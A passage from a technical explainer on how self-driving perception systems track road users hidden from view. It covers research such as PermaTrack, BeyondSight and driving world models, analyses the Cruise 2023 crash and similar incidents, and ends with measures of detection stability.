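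Scoring also penalizes systems for tracking hidden road users if the benchmark doesn't label them. Suppose a street has seven visible people and three hidden ones, and only the visible people are labeled. A system that correctly reports all ten gets a precision of 70%, because the three hidden people count as false positives. A system that forgets them gets 100%. *Offline Tracking with Object Permanence* (2023) describes this problem in the nuScenes tracking test, where correctly locating a vehicle behind an obstruction can count as an error.

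However, an "unobservable" object is not always hidden. *Far3Det* (2022) found that 15.6% of labelled nuScenes objects had no lidar returns, and that about a third of these were not behind anything. Many objects are too far away for the lidar but might still be visible to a camera. BeyondSight's training leaves out objects more than 55 metres away, which should remove many such cases but perhaps not all.

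### PermaTrack and simulated streets

To train a network to track hidden objects, developers need to know where those objects are, which ordinary recordings rarely show. *Learning to Track with Object Permanence* (Tokmakov, Li and colleagues, 2021) used simulated streets, where the simulator provides every object's position whether or not the camera can see it.

PermaTrack extends an earlier tracker called CenterTrack, which compares only two frames at a time. PermaTrack adds a recurrent memory, a grid of features that the network updates at each frame from the previous grid and the new image. The network can therefore retain information about a pedestrian who is out of view for many frames.

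The researchers tried several kinds of training label for hidden objects. The table shows the tracking score each kind produced on simulated videos. A perfect score is 100.

| Labels for hidden objects | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4 |
| True positions of all hidden objects | 62.2 |
| True positions, but only after the object has been visible for two frames | 65.9 |
| Same rule, but positions assume constant speed and direction | 67.0 |

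Labelling every hidden object did not help, because it penalised the network for missing cars that had never been visible. The researchers therefore labelled a hidden object only after it had been visible in two frames, the minimum needed to estimate its position and speed.

Tokmakov and colleagues found that training a network on made-up positions for hidden people worked better than training it on their true positions. In one simulated scene, a woman walks behind a bus stop and stops there. Nothing in the video indicates that she will stop, so the network cannot learn to predict her true position. The researchers instead labelled her as walking on at her last known velocity, which gave the network a rule it could learn. The drawback is that the network learns to predict that hidden people keep walking, even though some stop.

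Simulated video does not look quite like real video, so the researchers also trained on the real recordings in KITTI. When they trained on simulation first and KITTI afterwards, the network lost some of its ability to track hidden objects, and its score for cars fell from 83.3 to 75.7. Training on both together raised the score to 84.7.

The jointly trained PermaTrack averaged 70.5 across cars and people on KITTI, compared with 56.6 for the published CenterTrack. But CenterTrack's average rose to 64.4 when the researchers trained it on the same mixture of data. More than half of the gain therefore came from the extra training data, and about 6 points came from PermaTrack's memory and its training on hidden objects.

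PermaTrack also estimates whether each object is visible or hidden. To avoid false positives in the scoring, the researchers left hidden objects out of its output and used them only to restore an object's identity when it reappeared. That is enough to do well on a tracking benchmark, but a planner must account for the pedestrian while the van is still hiding them.

### How BeyondSight carries hidden objects forward

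BeyondSight passes hidden objects on to the planner. Papais and colleagues built it on SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving network that keeps a list of possible objects, much as StreamPETR does. At each frame, BeyondSight updates the list in three stages:

1. **Propagate.** The network moves each entry forward according to its past motion, without looking at the new images.
2. **Observe.** It combines these entries with new candidates and compares them with the camera features. The researchers train this stage only on observable objects, so it does not have to find a pedestrian in pixels that show a van.
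3. **Fuse.** For each object, it keeps whichever version has the higher confidence, from the propagate or the observe stage, and then refines it. It also estimates whether the object is currently observable.

Suppose a pedestrian is walking behind a van at 1.5 metres per second. Over half a second, the propagate stage moves the pedestrian's entry 0.75 metres and gives it a confidence of 0.4. The observe stage detects only the van and gives the pedestrian a confidence of 0.05. The fuse stage keeps the entry at 0.4, whereas an ordinary network would rely on the 0.05 and soon drop the pedestrian.

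This resembles a Kalman filter, which also predicts and then corrects, but BeyondSight learns both steps from data. Its training requires labels for hidden objects, so Papais and colleagues extended the nuScenes labels to create nuScenes-Permanence.

| Type of label | Number |
|---|---|
| Original labels for observable objects | 932,000 |
| Existing labels with no lidar or radar returns, which standard practice discards | 266,000 |
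| Positions filled in between an object's disappearance and return | 11,000 |
| Positions predicted for objects that never returned | 119,000 |
| Total | 1.33 million |

The paper calls this a 30% increase, but going from 932,000 to 1.33 million is a 43% increase. The 30% is the added labels' share of the new total.

About a third of the added labels are reconstructions. If an object reappears, the software fits a smooth path between the two sightings. If it does not, a forecasting model predicts where it went, and no later sighting can confirm the prediction. The researchers tested the method by deleting known positions and reconstructing them. The average error was 0.14 metres for gaps of up to two seconds and 1.11 metres for gaps of four to six seconds. This is good evidence that the labels are reasonable for ordinary movement, but the deleted positions came from objects that were in view,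 and people may behave differently behind a van. The benchmark also excludes sudden manoeuvres made out of sight, such as an unexpected stop or turn.

### How well BeyondSight remembers

SparseDrive scored 0 mAP on unobservable objects, and BeyondSight scored 0.249. The next table shows the effects of the labels and the network's design separately.

| | Trained on standard labels | Trained on extended labels |
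|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0 | 0.021 |
| With the propagate stage | 0 | 0.126 |
| With the propagate and fuse stages | 0 | 0.194 |
| Full BeyondSight | not tested | 0.249 |

The new stages brought no improvement without labels for hidden objects, and adding only the labels brought little. Accuracy on observable objects barely changed, at 0.415 for SparseDrive and 0.421 for BeyondSight. The additions slowed processing only slightly, from 6.1 to 6.0 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, although both rates are far below the 36 frames a second of the Tesla cameras described in 2022.

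The 0.249 is an average over the four nuScenes position tests, which accept a detection if its centre is within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres of the true centre. Papais and colleagues widen these limits for predicted positions as the object stays hidden. For a pedestrian last seen walking steadily at 1.5 metres per second and hidden for three seconds, the limits grow by about 1.4 metres, so the loosest test accepts errors of up to about 5.4 metres, which is more than the width of a traffic lane. A match under this test shows that the system kept the pedestrian in memory, but a planner could not rely on it to tell which lane the pedestrian was in.

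Performance also falls the longer an object stays hidden:

| Time hidden | Hidden objects kept | Entries for hidden objects that match nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 seconds | 62% | 85% |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 53% | 89% |
| 4 to 6 seconds | 35% | 98% |

Even in the first two seconds, the system has more than five false entries for every correct one, and after four seconds it has about 50. These figures probably overstate the problem for a planner, which can ignore the many very low-confidence candidates that networks of this kind produce. They still show that the system has trouble telling hidden objects from ones that aren't there.

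BeyondSight reduced the average planning error from 0.61 to 0.54 metres without any change to the planner. The error is the distance between the planned path and the path the recorded car took over the next three seconds. The plan never controlled a car, and if it slowed down for a hidden pedestrian when the recorded driver did not, the error would increase even if slowing down was safer. The improvement suggests that information about hidden objects is useful to a planner, but it is weak evidence that a car would have fewer crashes.

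Papais and colleagues also tested BeyondSight on 600 samples in which a hidden road user's path came near the car's. The collision rate fell from 0.163 to 0.08. If these are percentages, like the paper's other collision rates, the difference is perhaps one or two collisions, too few to show that BeyondSight is safer.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a person hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres.

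Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to work out why. Exponent's analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, describes what the car's software recorded.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened | What the software had |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The woman was on the pavement near the junction | A tracked pedestrian |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her in the next lane | A tracked pedestrian |
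| About −2 | The Nissan was carrying her on its bonnet and roof | An intermittent track and label |
| −0.78 | She landed in the taxi's lane, when the taxi was 6.6 metres from the point of impact | An intermittent track and label |
| −0.25 | The taxi began to brake and steer right | Occupied space ahead |
| 0 | The taxi's front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph | A collision on the side |
| 1.78 | The taxi stopped | A collision on the side |
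| 1.83 | The taxi began to pull over | A collision on the side |
| 5.8 | The wheels were turning at different rates | A fault that required the taxi to stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stopped for good | |

The software last correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. It then braked because it detected something in the space ahead, even though it could not identify it. This is the advantage of detecting occupied space, but the braking came too late. To avoid hitting her, the taxi would have had to start braking almost as soon as she landed, before a tracker had time to confirm a new object.

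To locate the collision, the software used tracking data from just before the impact, when the car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors. The sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classified the collision as a side impact.

After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a side collision, it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map marked the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so it started moving again after standing still for about a twentieth of a second.

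While the woman was under the car, its left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. Exponent does not say exactly when it detected them, so this may have happened before or after the car began to pull over. The software stopped the car only because her body was interfering with a wheel.

Exponent concluded that the intermittent label did not affect what the San Francisco taxi did after the collision, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The taxi's error was about position. In Tempe, by contrast, changing labels erased the history that the software could have used to predict Elaine Herzberg's path.

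Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the woman a "vanishing pedestrian" in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He argues that the software should not have forgotten someone who had just been hit a few feet away. He warns that much of Exponent's report is redacted and that Cruise commissioned it while trying to regain regulators' trust. The published timeline still supports his main point. The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, then lost her and moved the car without establishing where she was.

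A memory like BeyondSight's might not have placed her correctly. A system that assumed constant velocity would have predicted that she would continue across the road, and BeyondSight's benchmark excludes sudden movements like being thrown by another car. But a record of a person somewhere within a few metres would have been reason enough for the taxi to stay still, even without her exact position. Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until it has unambiguously located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it.

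Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that November, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary.

Other companies have had trouble with the area beside or beneath a car. In May 2025, a person on an electric scooter hit a stopped Zoox taxi in San Francisco and fell next to it. The taxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that the car, at speeds below 0.5 metres per second, could lose track of a person lying beside it and drive off. Zoox updated the software in 270 vehicles.

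In October 2025, a Waymo taxi in San Francisco drove over a cat called KitKat. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. But Mission Local (2025) reports that video shows the cat beneath the car for about 25 seconds before the car moved, and that witnesses saw the cat sitting in front of the car for several seconds before that. If the witnesses are right, the car had a chance to detect the cat and keep it in memory, but neither account establishes whether it did.

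### Objects that stay too long

A system can also rely too much on memory. Cruise blamed its taxi's March 2023 crash with an articulated bus on a prediction about the part of the bus that the taxi could no longer see.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (April 2023) explains that the taxi first detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one. The software predicted that the front section would keep moving and that the rear would follow it. The rear section was in plain view and slowing down, but the taxi braked too late and hit it at about 10 mph. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* says the car reacted to the predicted actions of the front section, "which it could no longer see". The company found no other collision with this cause in over a million driverless miles.

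The other kind of stale memory is a ghost, an entry for an object that has left. If a pedestrian walks behind a van and into a shop, a system with a long memory may keep predicting that the person is about to step into the road. Tokmakov and colleagues trained PermaTrack to keep an object even when it did not reappear where expected. If a ghost reaches the planner, the car may brake for an object that is no longer there.

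To remove ghosts without dropping real people, the system has to determine which parts of the road its sensors can see. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1, to a pedestrian being at a certain spot. If the spot is in plain view, and the detector finds 90% of pedestrians in plain view, one frame with no detection cuts the odds to 0.4 to 1, a probability of 29%. A second cuts the probability to 4%. Real misses tend to come in runs, so the true drop is smaller. If a van blocks the view, the missing detection is no evidence that the pedestrian is gone, and the probability should stay at 80%.

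BeyondSight does not make this calculation explicitly. Its fuse stage starts from the version of an object with the higher confidence, so it can start from a remembered pedestrian even when the sensors have a clear view of empty road. The network may correct this when it refines the entry, and it has learned to estimate whether each object is observable. Papais and colleagues nevertheless report that it sometimes keeps objects that have permanently left the scene.

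### How uncertainty should grow

An entry for a hidden object should become less precise with time. The tolerance that Papais and colleagues use for scoring gives a rough idea of how quickly:

extra distance = αt + βvt + γat²

Here t is the time since the system last observed the object, and v and a are its speed and acceleration at that moment. The researchers hid objects whose positions they knew, predicted where the objects went, and chose α, β and γ so that the tolerance would cover about 90% of the errors. For pedestrians, the values are 0.264, 0.146 and 0.177. If someone is walking steadily at 1.5 metres per second, the uncertainty grows by about half a metre for each second out of sight, compared with about a quarter of a metre if they are standing still. A filter that adds the same uncertainty for every object would not account for this difference.

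If the walker goes behind a parked van 5 metres long and keeps a constant speed, they would reappear after 3.3 seconds. Allowing for the uncertainty, the car should expect them after about 2.5 to 4.9 seconds. After 5 seconds, a simple prediction puts the walker in plain view, even if the cameras show an empty pavement. In that case, the system should keep the entry and move the estimate back to the area the cameras cannot see, because the walker has probably stopped behind the van or turned back.

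The planner also needs to account for the 10% of cases that the tolerance leaves out. A child who was walking at 1.5 metres per second could turn and run into the road at 4 metres per second, and after one second would be several metres from the predicted position. To cover such cases, Papais and colleagues suggest using simulated scenes, where the true positions are known, and recordings made from several viewpoints at once, so that one observer can see what is hidden from another.

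## What world models add and where they fail

BeyondSight keeps a hidden pedestrian in memory by predicting where the person has gone. A world model applies the same idea to the whole scene. It is a learned rule that takes the present state of the road and the car's own action, and predicts the next state:

next state = f(present state, action)

The state in a world model might be a list of road users, a grid of occupied space or a set of camera images. Because the rule for predicting the next state takes the car's action as an input, software can compare what would happen if the car braked with what would happen if it kept going. A good rule also gives several possible futures with a probability for each, since a cyclist may ride on, stop or turn off.

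### Predict, then correct

Predictions drift away from the real road, so a car that uses a world model while driving has to keep correcting it with sensor data. Let b(s) be the probability that the software assigns to each possible state s. When the car takes action a, the software first predicts the probability of each new state s′:

b⁻(s′) = sum over all s of p(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

It then corrects the prediction with the new observation o:

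b(s′) = p(o | s′) × b⁻(s′) ÷ C

Here p(o | s′) is the chance of that observation if the state were s′, and C is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A Kalman filter does the same thing with a simple, hand-written rule of motion, whereas a world model learns the rule from data.

Suppose a cyclist has just passed behind a parked van. Each second, a hidden cyclist has a 50% chance of staying hidden, a 40% chance of riding out into view and a 10% chance of turning into a driveway. A cyclist who comes into view stays there, and the detector finds 90% of cyclists in view. The table shows the probabilities if the detector reports nothing.

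| | Behind the van | In view | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After 1 second, predicted | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After 1 second, corrected | 78% | 6% | 16% |
| After 2 seconds, predicted | 39% | 38% | 23% |
| After 2 seconds, corrected | 59% | 6% | 35% |

After two seconds without a detection, the software still estimates a 59% chance that the cyclist is behind the van, which is a good reason to leave room when passing.

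The prediction also helps when the cyclist reappears. Suppose the detector reports a cyclist after two seconds and has a 1% false alarm rate. The probability that the cyclist is in view rises from 38% to 98%. Software with no memory might start from a 1% chance of a cyclist at that spot, and the same detection would raise it only to 48%. A car with an accurate memory can therefore act on less new evidence.

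The car's action matters too. If the car moves towards the centre of the road, its cameras can see further behind the van, so a missing detection becomes stronger evidence that the cyclist has gone.

### Three uses of the same term

Developers use "world model" for three kinds of system, and only one of them directly gives a car persistence.

| Use | When it runs | What it does about the cyclist |
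|---|---|---|
| State kept in the car | While driving | Stores where this cyclist probably is |
| Training signal | During training | Teaches a network how cyclists move |
| Simulator | During training and testing | Generates scenes with cyclists and vans |

A network trained on a million simulated cyclists can still lose track of a real one behind a van if it has nowhere to store information about that cyclist. News that a company has a world model is therefore weak evidence that its cars keep track of hidden road users.

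### A state kept in the car

Zuo, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GaussianWorld*, describe a system that carries its picture of the scene from frame to frame. It represents the scene with 25,600 soft-edged blobs, called Gaussians. Each has a position, a size, a rotation, a probability for each label and a feature that holds some of its history. The system takes the previous blobs, new images from six cameras and the car's measured movement, then updates the blobs in four steps:

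1. It shifts them to account for the car's movement and drops any that are now out of range.
2. It scatters new blobs at random in the area that has just come into range.
3. It moves the old blobs that probably belong to movable things, such as cars, and uses the images to work out what the new blobs represent.
4. It adjusts all the blobs to fit the images better.

It uses the result to predict what fills each small block of space. The researchers used the nuScenes recordings to compare it with one version that used only the present frame and another that combined image features from three past frames. They measured accuracy with the same overlap score as in the OccLinker tests.

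| | Accuracy | Time per frame | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present frame only | 19.73 | 225 ms | 6,958 MB |
| Three past frames combined | 20.42 | 382 ms | 10,019 MB |
| GaussianWorld | 21.87 | 228 ms | 7,030 MB |

The stored state improved accuracy by about 2 points. It added only 3 milliseconds because the system did not have to reprocess old frames. Removing the correction for the car's own movement reduced accuracy to 18.47, worse than with no memory. Keeping the blobs that represent movable objects still reduced it only from 21.50 to 21.17, so most of the benefit seems to come from remembering the static scene.

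Accuracy improved as the system processed more consecutive frames, up to about 20, or ten seconds of driving. It then fell slightly, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to poor labels at the edges of the scene. They also acknowledge that static objects are not fully consistent between frames, because the system separates moving objects from static ones imperfectly. It sorts objects by label, so a parked car counts as movable.

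GaussianWorld is good evidence that a car can keep a state from one frame to the next with little computation. It is weaker evidence that the car would keep track of the cyclist while hidden, because the paper does not score hidden road users separately. The system also uses the movement the car has already made rather than a proposed action, so it cannot compare braking with driving on.

*OccWorld* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an older system that instead forecasts how the scene around the car will change. It compresses a record of which space around the car is filled into a set of codes, then predicts the next set and the car's own next movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. It uses two seconds of history to forecast the next three seconds. It could predict how visible vehicles would move, but not the appearance of new ones.

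Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to give this kind of forecast a better memory in *MemAnchorWorld*. They started from SparseWorld, a network that advances its state in half-second steps. A detail lost from the state at one step is hard to recover later. MemAnchorWorld therefore keeps a separate store of up to 768 entries from about 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 seconds ago. Each entry records a small group of points, their likely labels, how reliable those labels are and when the car observed the points.

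To forecast a point on the road, the software moves the old entries to where they should be at the forecast time. It then uses relevant entries within 6 metres to correct the point's label, its position and the confidence that something is there. The table compares forecasts made from camera images.

| Forecast accuracy | 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | Fall from 1 s to 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
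| OccWorld | 11.55 | 8.10 | 6.22 | 46% |
| SparseWorld | 14.93 | 13.15 | 11.51 | 23% |
| MemAnchorWorld | 15.39 | 13.40 | 11.87 | 23% |

MemAnchorWorld was the most accurate at every forecast horizon, but it led SparseWorld by less than half a point, and its accuracy fell just as steeply at longer horizons. Retrieving memories alone raised average accuracy by only 0.04 points, the new correction step alone raised it by 0.11, and the two together raised it by 0.35.

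The software left most of the useful history unused. In forecasts one second ahead, the store held the right label for about a quarter of the points that the base network labelled wrongly, but the software corrected only about a tenth of those, or roughly 2.4% of all the wrongly labelled points.

Jia and colleagues also show two scenes in which one vehicle hides another. MemAnchorWorld predicted eight of the 13 hidden blocks of space, each 40 centimetres across, while SparseWorld predicted none. This is encouraging, but 13 such small blocks are too few to show how often MemAnchorWorld's memory would keep a hidden vehicle.

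### Prediction as a training signal

A network that predicts the next frames of a video has to learn how vehicles move and how one object hides another. Nobody has to label the video, because its later frames are the right answers. Tesla's AI chief, Elluswamy (2023), in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote*, presented an early video predictor and said that such predictions provided a simulator and also taught the network useful internal features.

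*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports a direct attempt to use those features for driving. NVIDIA took a network it had trained to generate driving video and retrained it to choose a path. The retrained network receives images from two front cameras and the car's movement over the past 1.6 seconds, and plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. It has about 2 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Alpamayo 1.5, the NVIDIA driving model used for comparison.

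Both networks drove 574 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each, in which their actions changed what they saw next. This is a stronger test than comparing a planned path with a recording, because a small steering error can grow into a large one. Alpamayo collided in 6.9% of drives and the new network in 4.2%.

Most of the improvement was in rear collisions, which fell from 5.3% to 3.0%. Frontal collisions fell from 1.0% to 0.9%, or from about six drives to about five. A car that lost track of a cyclist would be more likely to hit the cyclist with its front or side, so these results are weak evidence about memory. The two networks also differ in design and inputs, which makes it hard to tell how much the video training helped. When the new network drives, it uses only four compressed video frames, so it has learned about motion but keeps no lasting record of the scene.

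### Simulators that respond to the car

A recording cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. A simulator can use a world model, such as NVIDIA's OmniDreams, to generate new images that match the car's action. The driving network chooses a path, and a separate program called AlpaSim moves the car and the other road users on a map. OmniDreams then generates what the cameras would see, and the driving network uses those images to choose its next path.

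OmniDreams generates the images from a starting picture, a text description of the weather and lighting, and a drawing of the lanes with a box for each road user. It also keeps recent frames in memory, but the single-camera version stores only 24 of them, or 0.8 seconds of video, along with information from the starting picture. If a van hides a cyclist for three seconds, the stored frames no longer show the cyclist, who can still reappear in the right place because AlpaSim has kept the box. Persistence in this simulator therefore comes mainly from an explicit list outside the learned model.

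To check whether OmniDreams gives useful test results, NVIDIA ran four driving networks through 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs real recorded streets. The networks ranked in the same order in both simulators. This is encouraging, but three of the four were the same network with four, two or one cameras, and fewer cameras predictably gave worse driving. The tests also counted incidents only when the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path, while OmniDreams has its main advantage further from that path, where NuRec's images deteriorate quickly.

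Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. The simulator generates both camera images and lidar data, and engineers can control it by setting the car's actions, changing the road layout or writing instructions. They can also replay a real drive to test whether the car could safely have kept going instead of yielding. Waymo's examples include simulated scenes with a tornado and an elephant. Waymo gives no figures for how closely the simulated results match real ones. Wayve, a British developer, has a similar video generator called GAIA-2, with controls for weather, road users and the car's movement.

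Tesla's simulator takes past images and an action and generates the next images for all eight cameras, reversing the inputs and outputs of Tesla's driving network. Elluswamy described a drive in which the software passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Tesla replayed the scene with newer software, which left more room. Its engineers can also change a scene, for example by making a car in the next lane cut in. In 2025 Elluswamy showed a six-minute generated drive that responded to steering and braking, but Tesla has not published error rates for the simulator.

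Developers can also train driving software inside a simulator. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff et al. (2025) trained a network this way without hand-written driving rules, then used it in a real driver-assistance system. This shows that what a network learns in a generated world can transfer to the road.

### Whether a car needs an explicit model

Researchers who favor persistent world models argue that current systems depend too heavily on what is visible now. Papais and colleagues write that existing driving networks "implicitly couple actor existence to instantaneous observations". In *MemoBench*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that a car or robot must reason about "how the world has changed beyond its field of view". Zuo and colleagues point out that most of a street stays still between frames, so a network that combines frames without using that fact has to solve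 an unnecessarily hard problem.

In 2023, Elluswamy gave a different reason for wanting a world model. He showed a scene full of smoke and flying paper, which an occupancy network would struggle to represent because smoke fills space but a car can drive through it. Tesla therefore wanted "a more general world model that can really just represent arbitrary things". This supports learning to predict video, which does not require a list of hidden road users.

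The case against an explicit model is that a large end-to-end network may learn whatever memory it needs. Elluswamy argues that fixed boundaries between perception and planning discard information, and that it is better to let information flow through one network that outputs an action. He gives the example of a network that receives 30 seconds of video from seven cameras. That would be long enough to show almost any cyclist before a van hid them. But he did not say that Tesla's cars use exactly this much history, and a network may receive the video without using it.

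Tesla's best example shows prediction more clearly than memory. A car ahead began to spin on a highway, and the Tesla slowed down before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back towards its lane. The network had apparently learned what a spinning car is likely to do, but it didn't need memory to track the car, which was in view throughout. In another example, Tesla's newer software steered away from a pedestrian as soon as the person emerged from behind a car, which a network with no memory could also do.

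The best evidence for an explicit design comes from tests of BeyondSight. Training the end-to-end network SparseDrive on labels for hidden objects barely helped until the researchers added separate steps for prediction and correction. However, SparseDrive learned from less than six hours of driving, and Tesla has vastly more. A network trained to copy human drivers can also copy them more accurately if it remembers the cyclist, because people slow down for cyclists they have just seen disappear. Such moments are rare in ordinary driving, so learning from them may take a great deal of data.

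Chen and colleagues tested ten general video models and found that none reliably remembered objects that left the view, which suggests that size alone is not enough. Genie 3 may do better. According to *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars*, it can still show an object correctly after the view turns away and comes back.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, creating 1.5 million training examples about objects that disappear from view and objects that cannot pass through each other. A video model trained on these examples scored highest among models of its type on the team's own 300-question test. Together, these results favour training a network specifically to remember hidden objects and giving it somewhere to store them, but they do not show that engineers have to design the store by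 hand.

### Objects that vanish, merge or change

Chen and colleagues built their test from 360 videos. In each one, the camera shows an object that is moving or changing, turns away and later turns back. A model receives the first frame, a written description and, if it accepts one, the camera's path, then generates its own version. One of the scores checks whether the object returns:

score = share of frames after the return in which a detector finds the object × its average confidence in those frames

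If the detector finds a cyclist in 12 of 20 frames with an average confidence of 0.8, the score is 0.48. A model could score well by generating a similar cyclist in place of the original, so the researchers also ask questions about the object's identity, path and condition. They warn that a model can seem consistent by keeping the camera still. The real-world videos show indoor processes such as powder pouring, and the models were not built for driving, so the results are only indirect evidence about cars.

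Many published scores do not measure how well models handle hidden objects. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports a subject-consistency score of 96.2 on driving videos, compared with 90.4 for an openly available model. Chen and colleagues point out that benchmarks mostly judge objects that stay in view. A high subject-consistency score suggests little flicker, but it does not show whether the model would keep track of a cyclist hidden behind a van for a few seconds.

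Generated driving videos have their own errors. *InstaDrive* (2026) shows a scene from another generator, Panacea, in which a distant bus covers a pedestrian who is closer to the camera. *Extended Field of View Analysis for VideoGAN-based Trajectory Generation* (2026) tracks vehicles through generated top-down scenes and records an error when two vehicles become one or one becomes two. Disappearances are harder to judge because real vehicles also leave the area. Across 100 generated and 100 real scenes, vehicles disappeared only slightly more often in the generated ones.

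If these errors often make simulated cyclists cease to exist behind vans, a driving network trained in the simulator will learn that it is safe to ignore cyclists it can't see.

Generated worlds can also look realistic but be unsuitable for driving. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested existing planners in a range of generated worlds, and almost all of the worlds led to collisions or to the car leaving the road. The planners may have caused some of these failures, since they can make mistakes in real scenes too. But even videos that looked good could reduce the accuracy of perception software by 30% to 50%, which suggests that the images lacked details the software relied on.

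### Errors that grow and beliefs that persist

When a world model uses its own prediction as the input for the next one, errors build up. Jia and colleagues derive a general formula for this. In a simplified version, the first state has an error e₀, each step adds a new error ε, and each step multiplies the existing error by g:

error after K steps = gᴷ × e₀ + (1 + g + g² + … + gᴷ⁻¹) × ε

Suppose the first error is 20 centimetres, and each half-second step multiplies the error by g and then adds 10 centimetres. After three seconds, the error is 42 centimetres if g is 0.8, 80 centimetres if g is 1 and 160 centimetres if g is 1.2. New observations keep the error down while the car is driving, but a forecast of the next three seconds has to be made without them.

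Generated video deteriorates in a similar way. Even after NVIDIA improved OmniDreams' training, the measured distance between its output and real video (lower is better) rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 between 15 and 20 seconds. Before the improvement, it reached 409.2. Waymo also says longer simulations are harder to keep stable.

A strong expectation can have the opposite effect, making the software give too little weight to new evidence. Suppose a world model puts the chance that the hidden cyclist will turn round and ride back out at 1 in 100,000. If a detection is 90 times as likely when the cyclist is there as when the road is empty, one detection raises the probability to only 0.09%. Two raise it to 7.5% and three to 88%, if the detections' errors are independent. To avoid this, the model must leave a reasonable probability for unusual behaviour, which is difficult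 to learn from recordings of mostly ordinary traffic.

MemAnchorWorld shows roughly how often old information does harm. When the base forecast was right but the stored history was wrong, the correction spoiled 2.5% of points at one second ahead and 3.4% at three seconds.

### Computing cost and hidden states

GaussianWorld takes 228 milliseconds per frame on a powerful desktop graphics card, and a car at 30 metres per second travels almost 7 metres in that time. Elluswamy said in 2022 that Tesla's occupancy network ran in under 10 milliseconds on the car's own computer. The two networks perform different tasks, but a research system may have to become many times faster before it can be used in a car.

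Remembering raw video would take far more computing power. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds from all the cameras amounts to about 2 billion tokens, the small pieces of data that a network processes. He puts the limit for leading language models at a million or two, and those run in data centres. A car therefore has to compress past video heavily, and the network may discard information about the cyclist in the process.

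Simulators can use more computing power because they don't have to run in a car. OmniDreams generates four camera views at 12 frames a second on one data-centre processor and at 105 frames a second on 16. The cost of this computing limits how many situations a developer can test.

A learned state is also hard to inspect. An engineer can look up a cyclist in a list, and GaussianWorld's blobs at least have positions and labels, but an end-to-end network's memory may be spread across thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Even if an extra output that Tesla's engineers use for debugging shows a cyclist behind the van, the part of the network that controls the car may not be using that information.

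Engineers could use a simulator that responds to the car to test whether remembering a hidden cyclist changes how the car drives. They would run the same approach to a van twice, once after a cyclist has ridden behind it and once with no cyclist, and make the camera images identical from the moment the cyclist disappears. If the car passes the van at the same speed and distance both times, its memory of the cyclist is not affecting its driving.

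## Measuring stability and arguing that it is safe enough

The standard accuracy score, mAP, cannot show whether tracking or memory has made perception steadier. To calculate it, software pools the detections from every frame, ranks them by confidence and compares them with the labels, so shuffling the frames of a video would not change the score.

### Two detectors with the same accuracy

Suppose two detectors process the same 100 frames of a stopped lorry at 36 frames a second, and each detects it in 90. One misses every tenth frame, while the other misses ten frames in a row. If their boxes and scores are otherwise alike, they have the same mAP.

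| | Ten scattered misses | Ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a detection | 90% | 90% |
| Longest gap | 0.03 s | 0.28 s |
| Distance travelled in that gap at 30 m/s | 0.8 m | 8.3 m |
| Interruptions | 10 | 1 |
| Consistency between adjacent frames | 80% | 98% |
| Tracks lost, if the tracker deletes a track after five misses | 0 | 1 |

A tracker can easily bridge the scattered misses, but it loses the lorry during the long gap and then needs several more frames to confirm it again. The consistency measure from Tung and colleagues counts changes between adjacent frames. A long gap produces only two, so the detector with the long gap still scores better, which is why engineers need several measures.

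| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Longest gap | The longest time for which the detector misses an object that is in view |
| Fragmentation | How often the track of a real object breaks off and later resumes |
| Identity switches | How often the tracker gives a real object a new identity |
| Variation in box position | How much the error in the box's position changes over time, usually as a standard deviation |
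| Time to first stable detection | The time from when an object comes into view until the detector has found it in a set number of successive frames |

Variation is different from error. A box that is always 30 centimetres too far left has an error but no variation, so it does not make a parked car seem to move.

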